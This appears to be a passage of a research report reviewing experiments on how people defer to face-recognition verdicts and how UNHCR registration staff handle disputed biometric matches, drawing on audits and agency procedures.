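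Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. Among the volunteers, 18% distrusted other people's ability to identify a face, while 8% distrusted a computer's. Yet the labels swayed both groups equally. A previous verdict can therefore influence a reviewer whether or not a machine produced it, and a colleague's note in a paper register might do the same. However, the supposed human source was a neutral reviewer, not the person whose identity was in question.

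### Better than alone, worse than the system

Labels that are right only 50% or 60% of the time are a poor model of modern face recognition. Carragher and Hancock simulated a much more accurate system, basing its verdicts on those of a real one. In their first experiment, 53 volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with the system's verdicts, 97.6% of which were right. The volunteers knew this figure in advance and had been told to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

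With the verdicts, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while a control group of 46 people who got no help stayed at about 75%. The volunteers' sensitivity rose from 1.67 to 2.34, so accurate verdicts gave them useful information. But the system's sensitivity was 3.96. Someone who copied every verdict would have made two or three mistakes in 100 pairs. The volunteers made between 16 and 17, so they must have rejected many correct verdicts.

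They did not make up for this by catching the system's mistakes. When the system's verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by about 15 points on pairs showing different people and by about 5 points on pairs showing the same person, although these figures come from only four pairs of photographs. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system give wrong verdicts on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Participants still often accepted the wrong verdict.

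In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were of different people. The participants judged each pair first without help and then again with the answer of a real system that got all 160 right. They knew that the system's accuracy in similar tests was above 99.9%. Their answers improved, but none of them matched the system's accuracy. How far they followed the system had no measurable connection with their general trust in artificial intelligence.

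Part of the reason may be that people judge resemblance differently from the way software scores it. A separate group of 111 people rated how alike the faces were, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the system's scores, at about 0.5. A correctly matched pair can therefore look obviously different to a reviewer, who may then wrongly overrule the system in good faith.

Most earlier experiments used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. Mueller and colleagues made only one pair in ten a mismatch, which is closer to conditions in a registration office where most flags are correct. In such an office, a mismatch is a truthful newcomer wrongly flagged as a duplicate. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed nearly half of mismatches when one pair in ten was a mismatch, compared with a quarter when half of the pairs were. A reviewer who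 has confirmed many duplicates in a row may come to expect another.

### Time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how people use an automated system's verdict when they have only a brief look at the faces. The 129 participants, recruited in the United States, saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, they gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

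| Viewing time | Correct before the verdict | Correct after the verdict | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The verdict helped most when people had the least time, cutting the gap in accuracy between a two-second and a ten-second look by about half. People also changed their answers more often under time pressure. However, Hua and colleagues point out that they had made more mistakes to begin with, so an accurate system disagreed with them more often. Dividing the share of changed answers by the share of wrong first answers gives 0.48, 0.49 and 0.46 for the three viewing times. By this rough measure, time pressure hardly made people more willing to defer, and the paper's title overstates the effect.

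Aid workers in a hurry might accept more wrong verdicts. After a wrong verdict, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. This pattern is suggestive, but the difference between viewing times was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, too few to settle the question. Hua and colleagues had also run a preliminary experiment with easier faces, in which the predicted effects appeared but were not significant.

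The experiment gives clearer evidence that participants relied mainly on their own confidence when deciding whether to switch to the system's answer. When they had been guessing, they switched on 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on about 7% of pairs in both cases. Low confidence is a reasonable ground for taking advice, but it did little to help participants tell good advice from bad.

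### Difficult faces and inaccurate systems

People need to understand a task fairly well before they can notice that a system is doing it badly. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people in five European countries and divided them into 16 groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces, 24 of which showed the same person. Half of the groups saw pairs that earlier volunteers had found moderately hard, and the other half saw pairs that they had found very hard. After answering, most groups saw a system's suggestion with a similarity score and could change their answers. The experimenters set the system's accuracy at 95%, 50% or 5%, depending on the group.

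| Faces | System's accuracy | Correct before the suggestion | Correct after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Moderately hard | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Moderately hard | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Very hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Very hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Very hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

With the moderately hard faces, people gained from a good system and mostly resisted a terrible one. With the very hard faces, the terrible system did more harm than the good system did good. This is partly because people who are right 54% of the time have more correct answers to lose than errors to fix, but that does not explain the whole difference. On the very hard faces, the good system reduced people's errors by about 17%, while the terrible system reduced their correct answers by about 30%. On the moderately hard faces, the figures were 31% and 5%.

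In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had judged the moderately hard faces rated the accurate system as more useful than the inaccurate ones. Those who had judged the very hard faces saw much less difference between the systems. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system works, especially where users could not do the job unaided.

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can face an error rate close to 95%, even though a system wrong that often sounds absurd because anyone who knew could do the opposite of what it suggested. In the earlier illustration where very few applicants tried to enrol twice, only 9% of flags were true, so about nine in ten of the flags the reviewer saw were false.

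The experiment also exaggerates the danger in one respect. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues created wrong verdicts by reversing the similarity score, so each wrong verdict appeared as certain as the correct one it replaced. Real systems tend to err on borderline pairs, where a reviewer could see from a displayed score that the verdict was uncertain.

Other groups worked with a system whose accuracy changed during the task. When its accuracy fell from 95% to 5%, people judging the moderately hard faces were correct 71% of the time before seeing its suggestions and 67% after. In a group that was notified whenever the system changed, the score fell only from 70% to 69%. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can prevent misplaced trust. A difference of three points between two groups of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion, although the idea is easy to test.

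### Scores and stated accuracy

An agency can show its staff the similarity score behind a verdict or only the verdict. Mueller and colleagues gave 54 participants a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. The other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity was almost the same in both groups, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more towards answering "match" and so more often accepted pairs of different people as matches.

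People who saw scores changed their confidence ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. The yes/no group could not make this distinction and became as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones.

It is less certain that the system's yes/no answers caused the lean towards "match". The separate group of 111 people, who had no help from a system, leaned that way about as much as the yes/no group did in its unaided answers. Some lean was to be expected because nine in every ten pairs showed the same person. The scores may have reduced it, and the yes/no answers may have added little. The comparison is imperfect because the separate group had already seen all the faces once when rating their similarity.

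Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found that a score helps less when it is shown with a verdict. They showed 75 people in Germany a yes/no verdict for every pair and added a similarity percentage for half of them. The percentage raised accuracy by about one point and made people more certain of their answers. It did not help them reject wrong verdicts, and their average accuracy on those pairs was slightly lower with it. People may weigh a score as evidence when they see it alone but treat it as support for the verdict when they see both.

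The same researchers tested whether the accuracy figure shown to users affects their performance. In total, 94 people judged 192 pairs of faces, with help on three-quarters of them from a system that was about 93% accurate. The screen gave the system's accuracy as 95% for some pairs and 70% for others, and for others it gave no figure. People did best with no figure and worst with 70%, but the differences were not significant. Many of the faces must have been fairly easy, because 30 of the 94 participants beat the system's accuracy on the pairs they judged without help.

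In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 78 people judge sets of pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% showed different people. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people leaned towards "match" in the two sets with few mismatches. This agrees with the results from London. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how well people spot rare mismatches, because those two sets of 40 pairs contained only four and two mismatches.

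### The order of advice

In most offices, staff see the system's answer before forming their own. In a second paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the Munich researchers tested three alternatives. All three experiments used a real system that was right for 92.5% of face pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed it for only 27% of those pairs. When they did, they were more likely to follow the verdict than when it appeared automatically, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't, they avoided some of the system's errors but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same for both halves.

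In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a similarity score. They did so on 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow it. This made them less accurate, because the verdict was usually right.

In the third experiment, 86 people gave a first answer with no help, saw the system's verdict only if it disagreed with them, and then gave a second answer. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% when the verdict appeared at once. That difference was not significant, but waiting changed how people treated the advice. They switched answers in 59% of cases where the system was right and they were wrong, but in only 16% of cases where the system was wrong and they were right. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

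Showing people the system's verdict only when it disagreed with their own made them better at handling those disagreements. However, they got no warning when they made the same mistake as the system, so 26% of the system's errors never came up for review.

### When a reviewer improves on the system

A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. The published results allow this comparison for three of the studies. The figures for Hua and colleagues are estimates based on their counts of changed answers.

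| Experiment | System's errors per 100 pairs | System errors that people corrected | New errors that people introduced | Errors in the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, first experiment | 2.4 | At most 2.4 | At least 14 | 16.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | 7.7 | About 2 | About 15 | 21.1 |
| Kokje and colleagues, verdict shown at once | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Kokje and colleagues, verdict shown after a disagreement | 7.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

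People both accepted wrong verdicts and rejected right ones. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, rejecting right verdicts caused far more errors. When a participant and the system disagreed, the system was right about nine times in ten, so participants would have done best to give way every time. Instead, they gave way in about half of the disagreements where the system was right and about 40% of those where it was wrong.

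These figures complicate the usual complaint about automation bias. Someone who gets 65% of pairs right has good reason to defer to a system that gets 92% right, even if doing so occasionally leads to an error. Telling such a person to be more sceptical would produce more wrong answers overall, though it could protect some of the people whom the system gets wrong. An agency might accept extra errors of one kind to prevent a more serious kind, but that is a decision about whom to protect and will not make the process more accurate.

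The Munich participants did better mainly because they were better at the task. Their first answers in the third experiment were right about 88% of the time, close to the system's 92.5%, and they had correctly judged three-quarters of the pairs that the system got wrong. Even so, their combined result beat the system by less than one point, and only when they had answered before seeing its verdict.

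People and software can be much more accurate together if they judge independently. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which researchers statistically combined the independent judgements of one trained facial examiner and one algorithm, and got every answer right. Independence matters because averaging can cancel out errors that the two make separately. A reviewer who has seen the algorithm's verdict and shifted towards it may repeat some of its errors, and averaging can't cancel errors they share.

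### Lists of candidates

Fingerprint examiners often work from a list of candidates that software has ranked by similarity, and some passport staff do the same with faces. The evidence here concerns faces. In a 2015 study by White and colleagues, described by Carragher and Hancock, software searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most like the one in question. Participants picked out the right person only 45% of the time when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected all eight faces only 45% of the time when the person was absent. Passport officers who used such software every day also made errors on more than half of the lists. A later study found that longer lists led to more mistakes among both professionals and novices. These error rates do not carry over to fingerprint examiners, who compare ridge details. But any such list poses the same difficulty,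 because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different. An agency that sends staff several possible duplicates instead of one may appear to give them more information, but it also gives them a harder task.

### From photographs to a person's account

None of the experiments in these eight papers involved aid workers at a registration desk or required participants to weigh a person's account against a match. Most participants were students or people paid to take part online, with no professional experience of comparing faces. Some could earn a small bonus for accuracy, but no one lost food or money when they were wrong. Real consequences might make staff more careful, but they might also make them more reluctant to overrule a system, depending on which kind of mistake gets them into trouble.

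Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they should be in a good biometric system. Experimenters need enough wrong verdicts to analyse, so most made 2% to 8% of verdicts wrong, and the early studies used much higher rates. An aid worker might see hundreds of correct verdicts before a wrong one. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment suggests that a long run of correct verdicts makes the next wrong one harder to catch, but this evidence comes from very few answers.

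Faces are also unusual among biometrics because people can compare them by eye. Howard and colleagues use this to explain why people and software may fail on the same pairs. It also matters for aid work, because an ordinary official cannot look at two irises, or two sets of fingerprint ridges, and judge whether they belong to the same person. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people rely more on a bad system when the faces are hard to compare. People may rely on it even more when they cannot make the comparison at all, though no experiment here tested that.

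The official may, however, have evidence that the software never used. An applicant can name the village where she was staying on the day of the earlier enrolment, and a neighbour can confirm it. A file may give the age of the person who enrolled. This evidence is independent of the scan, so in principle it could help an official catch errors that a second look at a photograph would miss. Its value depends on the official's sensitivity to testimony, meaning how well the official can tell a true account from a false one. These experiments did not measure that.

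The experiments also cover only matching errors. A perfect reviewer comparing the photographs of Farrah Uleh, the Kenyan recorded as a Somali refugee, would have confirmed that both files were his but learned nothing about his nationality.

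## Why staff side with the database

Volunteers in the face-matching experiments could reject a computer's decision without consequences for themselves. Aid workers use a system that their employer or a partner agency chose, and they work under the rules and pressures that come with it. Researchers and auditors have described those pressures in some detail, but they have written much less about what an official does when an applicant disputes a match. Most explanations of why staff defer to the database are therefore inferences from how the organisation works.

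Much of the evidence comes from The Engine Room, which interviewed 21 people, including agency staff, researchers, consultants and funders, between May and September 2022. The interviews dealt mainly with policy, data protection and funding rather than individual decisions.

### Systems bought to stop fraud

Agencies adopt biometrics largely to prevent fraud and duplicate claims, and donors encourage their use. Interviewees told The Engine Room that donors want detailed proof of where their money went, and that some audits happen up to ten years after a project ends. Several said WFP had at times made funding conditional on using its SCOPE platform. *The biometric assemblage* (Madianou, 2019) calls this pressure the "logic of audit". Agencies compete for short-term grants and must show results, and biometric systems give them instant figures on recipients and distributions.

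A system bought to stop fraud presents a flag to the official as a suspected second claim. The flag could also be a false match, a clerk's mistake, or a record left when a relative registered the applicant as a child. There is good evidence that agencies buy these systems to stop fraud. It is reasonable to infer that this purpose makes officials more suspicious of the person in front of them, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

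Agencies also collect biometrics for reasons other than controlling fraud. One informant told Holloway and colleagues that their agency collects them to "anchor identities" at registration and that distributing cash is secondary. Madianou gives more weight to commercial interests, governments' security concerns and enthusiasm for new technology. In support, Madianou notes that UN auditors looked at five country operations using BIMS in 2016 and found only one that used biometrics to identify people at distributions. But this finding doesn't rule out fraud control as the main purpose, because an agency can catch people who enrol twice without scanning them at a distribution.

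Holloway and colleagues state that agencies typically accuse people of fraud before they question the technology. This would be the most direct evidence of suspicion, but they give no place, date or number of accusations. They cite Hosein and Nyst (2013), Jacobsen (2017) and Sepúlveda Carmona (2019). Hosein and Nyst wrote for Privacy International about how aid programmes enable surveillance. The Engine Room uses the same Jacobsen article to describe network failures in Tanzania that delayed and cancelled food distributions, which is a failure of technology but not an accusation of fraud. Holloway and colleagues therefore do not provide enough support for the word "typically".

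They also quote two aid workers who describe the opposite. One said that when a voice check fails for a deaf person, or a fingerprint scan for someone who has lost their limbs, staff usually use a relative's biometrics instead. The other said that people whose iris scan fails get a bank card or a mobile wallet. In the first worker's examples, anyone can see why the technology failed, but an official looking at a match has no such visible sign that it could be wrong.

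### Blame and authority

If an official ignores a flag and the applicant turns out to have claimed before, the system holds a record of the warning. If the official acts on a mistaken flag, the applicant will struggle to prove the mistake. The agency faces a similar imbalance. Donors can withdraw money from an agency that pays people twice, but someone it wrongly refuses can seldom sue, because UN agencies have immunity in national courts, according to experts who spoke to The Elephant. A former official of a large agency told The Engine Room that technology can also draw attention away from an organisation's own practices.

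*Audit of arrangements for fraud prevention, detection and response* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), examined how UNHCR handles fraud by its staff, suppliers and partner organisations. Locally recruited, affiliate and junior staff received 61% of disciplinary sanctions and 85% of dismissals and other terminations. Many registration desk workers probably belong to these groups. But the audit does not give these groups' share of the workforce, so the figures can't show that junior employees are more likely to lose their jobs than senior ones.

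Other figures in the audit suggest that UNHCR rarely punishes people. Between July 2021 and June 2025, it opened investigations into 8% of the complaints it received. Of 333 confirmed cases of misconduct from 2020 to 2024, only 59% led to a sanction, partly because some people left before the process ended. These figures cover all kinds of misconduct and are not specific to decisions to overrule a match. Fear of blame is still a plausible reason for deference, since an official could fear even an unlikely punishment if it meant losing a job. However, the published evidence includes no case of an official being punished for believing an applicant.

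There is stronger evidence that staff lacked the authority to overrule the database. In the Afghan programme, no UNHCR employee could overturn a match, and Kenyan registrars had no procedure for approving an applicant who was in the refugee database. Officials in both places had to follow the result whatever they thought of it, so their refusals are weak evidence that they trusted it.

Staff of partner organisations may be in the same position today. UNHCR and WFP let other aid organisations use their systems, and The Engine Room warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a large agency holds the data and a smaller one delivers the aid. One interviewee from a medium-sized organisation said WFP wanted to be the Amazon of the humanitarian world, with other organisations as its delivery drivers. A partner's employee could see a refusal on the screen but be unable to open or correct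 the record behind it, although The Engine Room does not describe such a case.

### Guidance, training and time

The Engine Room found that agencies rarely turn their policies into practical instructions, and that local offices lack the training, money and staff to carry them out. One practitioner said the policies were generally good "but nobody knows about them". The researchers compared the policies of eight large organisations and found that only the ICRC and Oxfam had published one specifically on biometrics. UNHCR had an internal document on the subject that the researchers could not see.

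Missing guidance is the best-documented of the organisational causes, although much of the evidence concerns how staff protect data. It also does not explain why staff would side with the system, since an official with no instructions could just as easily believe the applicant. Missing guidance probably favours the database because the software already has a default. If the registration screen will not advance after a match, the official has to do extra work to help the applicant but not to refuse.

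Time pressure may similarly lead officials to side with the database, even though it hardly made volunteers in the experiments more willing to defer to a system. Those volunteers had all the evidence in front of them, whereas an official may have to find an old paper file or telephone someone who knows the family. A match appears within moments, but evidence against it may take days to arrive, and an official with a long queue outside may never look for it.

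The funding cuts have probably made this worse. UNHCR's workforce fell from 19,500 in December 2024 to 14,500 in 2025, according to OIOS. Its registration capacity fell faster than the number of people it registered, so the remaining staff probably each had more cases.

The cuts also weakened checks by colleagues. OIOS found that UNHCR had not dealt with the erosion of "segregation of duties", the rule that the person who carries out a transaction should not also approve it. Temporary staff had taken over some functions, and some lacked the capacity to review transactions independently. The audit mainly concerned money, purchasing and recruitment. If registration offices lost experienced staff in the same way, fewer people would be available to recheck a disputed match, but the audit did not test this.

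Outside scrutiny is harder to assess. OIOS reports budget cuts of at least 30% for the UNHCR units that support compliance and at least 25% for independent oversight. UNHCR (2025) lists 15 internal audits and advisory reviews for 2024–2025, compared with 25 the year before and 18 the year before that. These totals vary too much to show what effect the cuts had.

### What agencies say about the technology

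In 2019 NBC reported claims by refugees and former employees that UNHCR staff had taken bribes, including in large operations in Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda. UNHCR rejected what it called "widespread allegations" against its workforce, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud accusations at UN refugee agency highlight importance of biometric systems*. It said it investigated every allegation and had taken 60% more disciplinary actions in 2018 than in 2017. It also said biometric registration "makes theft of identity virtually impossible" and that it screened refugees at several stages of resettlement, including just before departure.

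The claim that identity theft is virtually impossible is fairly strong for one kind of fraud. If someone sells a refugee's place on a resettlement flight, a scan before departure should reveal that the wrong person has turned up. But the scan can't show whether an employee demanded money to put the right person on the list, or whether the name and nationality stored with a fingerprint are true. An official who had heard only the claim about identity theft might easily conclude that the rest of the record was just as reliable.

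Some staff pass on their agency's confidence in biometrics to the people they serve. Employees of a large agency told The Engine Room that when people did not want to give their biometrics, officials stressed the advantages over paper, which usually overcame their concerns. The employees did not say whether those people had changed their minds or given in. The Engine Room also cites Cheesman's finding that aid workers in Jordan dismissed women's worries about the health effects of repeated iris scans. The aid workers may have been right about the health risk, but this is one of the few documented cases of staff discounting what recipients told them about the technology.

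In private, many people in the sector are less convinced. Most of The Engine Room's interviewees had seen no new evidence that biometrics bring benefits in humanitarian work. One aid worker told Holloway et al. that most colleagues admit fraud by recipients is tiny compared with fraud elsewhere in the organisation, but still cite recipient fraud to justify biometrics. Staff can therefore follow a system without much faith in it, so a lack of authority or guidance explains why they side with the database better than public claims of reliability do.

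Critics have sometimes made too much of the early claims. Madianou quotes the remark from the Afghan trial that the machine could not make a mistake, then estimates that errors may have deprived up to 11,800 people of aid. She gets this figure by applying an error rate of up to 3% to the 396,000 people UNHCR had turned away by October 2002. But staff had refused almost all of these people before the iris trial began, so any mistakes in those cases were human errors.

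### The case for following the system

Testimony can be false, and people can coach each other in what to say. Farrah Uleh told UNHCR that he had fled a country he had never visited, and some Somalis have obtained Kenyan identity cards by posing as a Kenyan's child. A researcher told Holloway and colleagues that refugees in Uganda welcomed verification because they knew others were exaggerating the size of their families. They expected less fraud to mean more aid for everyone else. Holloway and colleagues say agencies have in practice used biometric verification to reduce total aid, but the refugees' objection to false claims was still fair.

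Officials can be dishonest too. According to OIOS, UNHCR received 7,698 complaints of misconduct in the four years to June 2025, and almost 1,100 (14%) concerned refugee status or resettlement. Most complaints never led to an investigation, so it is unknown how many were true. UNHCR's reported losses to fraud averaged 0.01% of its revenue, compared with 0.44% at WFP, and the auditors took this as a sign that UNHCR may be failing to detect or report fraud. UNHCR therefore has little basis for assuring refugees that its staff rarely cheat.

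A fingerprint check works the same way for a poor applicant as for one with money or a relative in the office. This is an advantage over the Kenyan vetting committees, where clan loyalty and bribes can decide who passes. Biometric Update reports that refugees interviewed by NBC agreed that biometrics were a step forward but expected other kinds of cheating to increase. That seems reasonable, because an official who can't change the result of a scan can still charge for an appointment or enrol someone under a false name.

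Agencies also have a good reason to limit who can overrule a match, since a dishonest official with that power could take bribes to make exceptions. But a strict ban stops honest officials from helping people the system has wrongly flagged. An agency that does not know how often either happens can't tell whether its rule protects more people than it harms.

The system's accuracy can also justify relying on it. If 99 out of 100 flags are correct, an official who follows them all will make far fewer mistakes than one who judges by who seems honest. But flags are less reliable where few people try to register twice, because false matches make up a larger share of them. Holloway and colleagues cite a study in Ethiopia which found that fewer than 500 of more than 500,000 registered refugees, or less than 0.1%, were registered twice.

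| False flags among new applicants | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 99% |

Following every flag would be sensible in the last case but unfair in the first, and officials can't tell which case applies unless the agency measures its false-flag rate and tells them. The Ethiopian figure may also be low because biometrics had already deterred people from trying.

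### Whether doubt changes what staff do

An official who relies on the system for good reasons and one who trusts it too much will behave the same way until there is a specific reason to doubt a result. Then the first will stop and check, while the second will refuse the applicant anyway.

A person's denial is usually not enough reason to reject a database match. Suppose the database flags 99 people as already registered and is right about 98 of them. Nearly everyone flagged may say they have never registered, including most of the 98 who have, so a denial barely changes the odds that a flag is wrong.

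A conflict between the applicant and the stored record is much more informative. Suppose the applicant is a woman and the matching record describes a man. If the system has confused her with a stranger, there is about an even chance that the stranger is a man. If the match is correct, someone must have entered the wrong sex, which might happen once in 1,000 records. The 99 flags would then include, on average, about 0.5 false ones and 0.1 true ones with this conflict, so about five in six of the conflicting flags would be false. Even if clerks entered the wrong sex once in 100 records, a third would be false. An official can therefore be wrong to trust the system in a case like this one, even if it deserves trust in general.

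The documented cases vary in how staff responded to doubt.

| Setting | Reason to doubt the result | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan return centre, opening day | The system was new | Made further checks before refusing two people |
| Identity card office, Kenya | The applicant had been enrolled at the age of two, and both parents had Kenyan cards | Refused the card |
| Bank machines, Jordan | Sunlight was falling on the camera | Told people to come back when the machine was in the shade |
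| UNHCR, Jordan | Refugees said the scanner could not read their eyes | Asked for a medical report |
| Cash aid by telephone, Somaliland | The recipient's voice did not match | Called the person and let them try again |

Staff seem most willing to question the technology when it fails to recognise someone, perhaps because they can often see the cause and most people have had trouble with a machine. The Kenyan refusal is the clearest example of a match outweighing good evidence against it, although the registrar may only have been following a rule.

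These are a few incidents, mostly reported by recipients or by the agencies themselves. An agency with named records could get better evidence from its own files by checking how often, and how quickly, officials confirmed matches in which the recorded age or sex conflicted with the applicant's. If they confirmed these as often and as quickly as matches with no conflict, they would be deferring to the system even when they had good reason not to.

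## Agency rules on disputed matches and what auditors found

UNHCR's current rules give staff more freedom to disregard a match than they had at the Afghan return centres. *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*, part of UNHCR's online registration guidance, tells staff that a biometric check "should not, on its own, be used to exclude individuals" from protection or assistance. UNHCR offices must also have "litigation procedures" for cases where biometrics suggest that someone is not who they claim to be. Clerks send people whose data conflict to a litigation desk, which is a table at the registration site, not a court.

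### From a match to the litigation desk

The most detailed published instructions are in UNHCR's *Standard Operating Procedures for the Biometric Registration of Refugees in XXX* (2018), a template for country offices to fill in. It covers exercises that add biometrics to the records of people already registered, and was written for an older version of proGres.

A clerk first scans the person's thumbs. If BIMS finds nothing, the person goes on to an interview. If it finds a match, the screen shows a photograph and personal details, and the clerk sends the whole family to the litigation desk. A registration officer there interviews the person who matched and decides whether that person may continue or must leave. The rest of the family can continue.

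When the details on the screen differ from what the person says, staff must first scan more fingers, because poor scans cause most such problems. If the conflict remains, UNHCR gives staff three possible explanations. In a "false linkage", the biometrics point to the wrong proGres record because someone made a mistake at enrolment or the person enrolled earlier under another identity. In a false match, the photograph does not look like the person at the desk, perhaps because of an old picture or "an honest system mistake". In a false non-match, the person claims to be enrolled but BIMS can't find them.

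UNHCR has told its own staff that BIMS makes mistakes, whatever it has told the press about identity theft. But it gives no separate instructions for correcting each kind of error. The screen shows an unfamiliar name both when someone has enrolled under two names and when the system has confused them with a stranger, and the officer has to tell the two cases apart mainly by the photograph and the interview.

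The photograph should be more useful here than the face-matching experiments suggest, because a false fingerprint match can link the applicant to someone of any age and either sex, and the two faces will often be obviously different. But an officer who trusts the system can attribute a poor resemblance to an old picture, as the template allows.

In its planning guidance, UNHCR now asks the registration manager to review and endorse any decision to remove a person from registration. It does not ask for this when staff let someone continue, so refusing someone takes more work. If offices follow this rule, it should counteract some of the pressure to side with the database.

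Many offices search for earlier registrations at the reception desk, before anyone has interviewed the applicant. In its reception instructions, UNHCR says that a person found to be already registered should have "no need" to proceed to the registration interview. If the earlier registration was in the same country, staff counsel the person and do not register them again. This is sensible when the match is correct, but a newcomer who is falsely matched could lose the interview at which they might have shown that the record belonged to someone else. Local procedures determine whether they reach a litigation desk.

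The template has a similar gap. It lists people with blocked ration cards among the cases for the litigation desk, but under its pre-screening instructions, clerks remove them two steps earlier. An office that followed the pre-screening instructions would turn these people away without a hearing.

### How a dispute becomes a fraud allegation

At a first registration, UNHCR relies heavily on testimony. If people have no official documents, UNHCR tells staff to record their details "as declared". Staff can also consider informal evidence, such as school reports, membership cards and social media accounts. Before ending the interview, they should read the record back so that the person can correct it.

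UNHCR treats testimony that contradicts an existing record with more suspicion. It defines an inconsistency broadly, as new information that does not agree with what it already holds. But most of the examples it gives staff are types of "misrepresentation", and the rest are fraudulent documents and multiple registration. If registration staff can't resolve an inconsistency, or consider it significant, they should refer it to the office's anti-fraud focal point "to be treated as a fraud allegation".

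This is better evidence of built-in suspicion than Holloway and colleagues' claim that agencies typically accuse people of fraud first. UNHCR does tell staff to try to resolve the conflict before they refer it. But a truthful person whom the system has matched with a stranger may have no way to resolve it, and under the procedure they then become a suspect. The guidelines on what happens next are on UNHCR's internal network, so applicants cannot look up what rights they have in a fraud inquiry.

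The template's wording also implies guilt. After a positive match, the officer must record the number of the individual "who tried to be registered more than once". An official who opened the file later would see a note about an attempt to register again, even if the person had misunderstood the process.

UNHCR's guidance now takes some account of problems like those in Kenya. It tells offices to screen out citizens of the host country and, where relevant, to warn local people that registering as refugees could make it harder to use their rights as citizens. However, if the child of a refugee and a citizen has no formal proof of nationality, offices should register the child with the refugee parent's status and nationality. This gets the child help quickly, but it can also record a citizen as a foreigner in the database. An official who later compares that record with the child's account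 would need to know about the rule to understand why they differ.

### Failed scans and refusals

The rules are more lenient when the equipment can't capture a person's biometrics. UNHCR says that capture normally takes about 90 seconds and that staff should spend no more than five minutes on one person before marking "unable to capture" and giving a reason. This rule applies to enrolment, so it does not require a bank in Jordan to offer a card after five minutes of failed scans.

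People may also refuse biometrics on "legitimate grounds" related to their personal situation. Those who refuse remain entitled to international protection, and the office may register them and find another way for them to get aid. This right is limited because staff decide which grounds are legitimate. Where a government runs registration, its own policy may also apply instead.

If someone says they have enrolled but the system can't find them, the template lists two possible explanations. The person may have enrolled at a site whose data have not yet been synchronised, or may be "confused" and never have enrolled. The template does not include worn fingerprints here, although staff will already have tried other fingers. Without a connection to the central database, UNHCR staff can search only a local copy, so a failed search at a remote site is poor evidence against someone who says they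 enrolled elsewhere.

When an enrolled person's records become hard to match, UNHCR advises staff to confirm the person's identity by other means and then take new biometrics. It also recommends updating children's biometrics every two to three years as they grow.

### Reasons, complaints and deadlines

When a person does not qualify for registration, UNHCR requires the registration officer to explain the reasoning "clearly and sensitively", but the template does not require a written decision. Someone who gets only a spoken explanation will find it hard to show another official what the first one decided or why.

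The template has no appeal procedure. The litigation desk can refer registration problems to more senior registration staff, and the most complex protection cases to a protection officer for a final decision. These referrals are internal, and the template does not state that applicants have a right to demand one.

UNHCR's current data protection policy, adopted in 2022 and mandatory for all its personnel, offers another way to dispute a record. According to UNHCR's *Data protection*, the policy includes processes for people to exercise their rights over their data, complain and request redress. A successful complaint might correct a false nationality or separate two people's records, but it is less clear whether it would restore a ration withheld in the meantime.

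UNHCR's own staff supervise its data protection. Its *Data Protection Guidance*, written for the previous policy, placed the data protection officer in the Division of International Protection. In country offices, the focal point was in principle the most senior protection officer. That officer has the authority to get a record changed, but is also a colleague, and perhaps the manager, of whoever made the disputed decision.

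Most people may not know they can complain. Lepapa reports that none of the double-registered Kenyans interviewed for The Elephant were offered a chance to correct or delete their data, or to complain, before UNHCR shared it with the government. UNHCR told Lepapa that it informs refugees, verbally and in writing, about what data it collects and who it may share it with. Both accounts could be true if staff explained the data sharing but not the options to correct, delete or complain, or if practice improved after the interviewees registered.

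| Question | What UNHCR's rules require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person review a disputed match? | Yes, at a litigation desk | Reception staff may stop the process before an interview |
| Can staff overrule the system? | Yes, they decide whether registration continues | No separate steps for correcting each type of error |
| Does the applicant get reasons? | Yes, an explanation from the registration officer | The template does not require it in writing |
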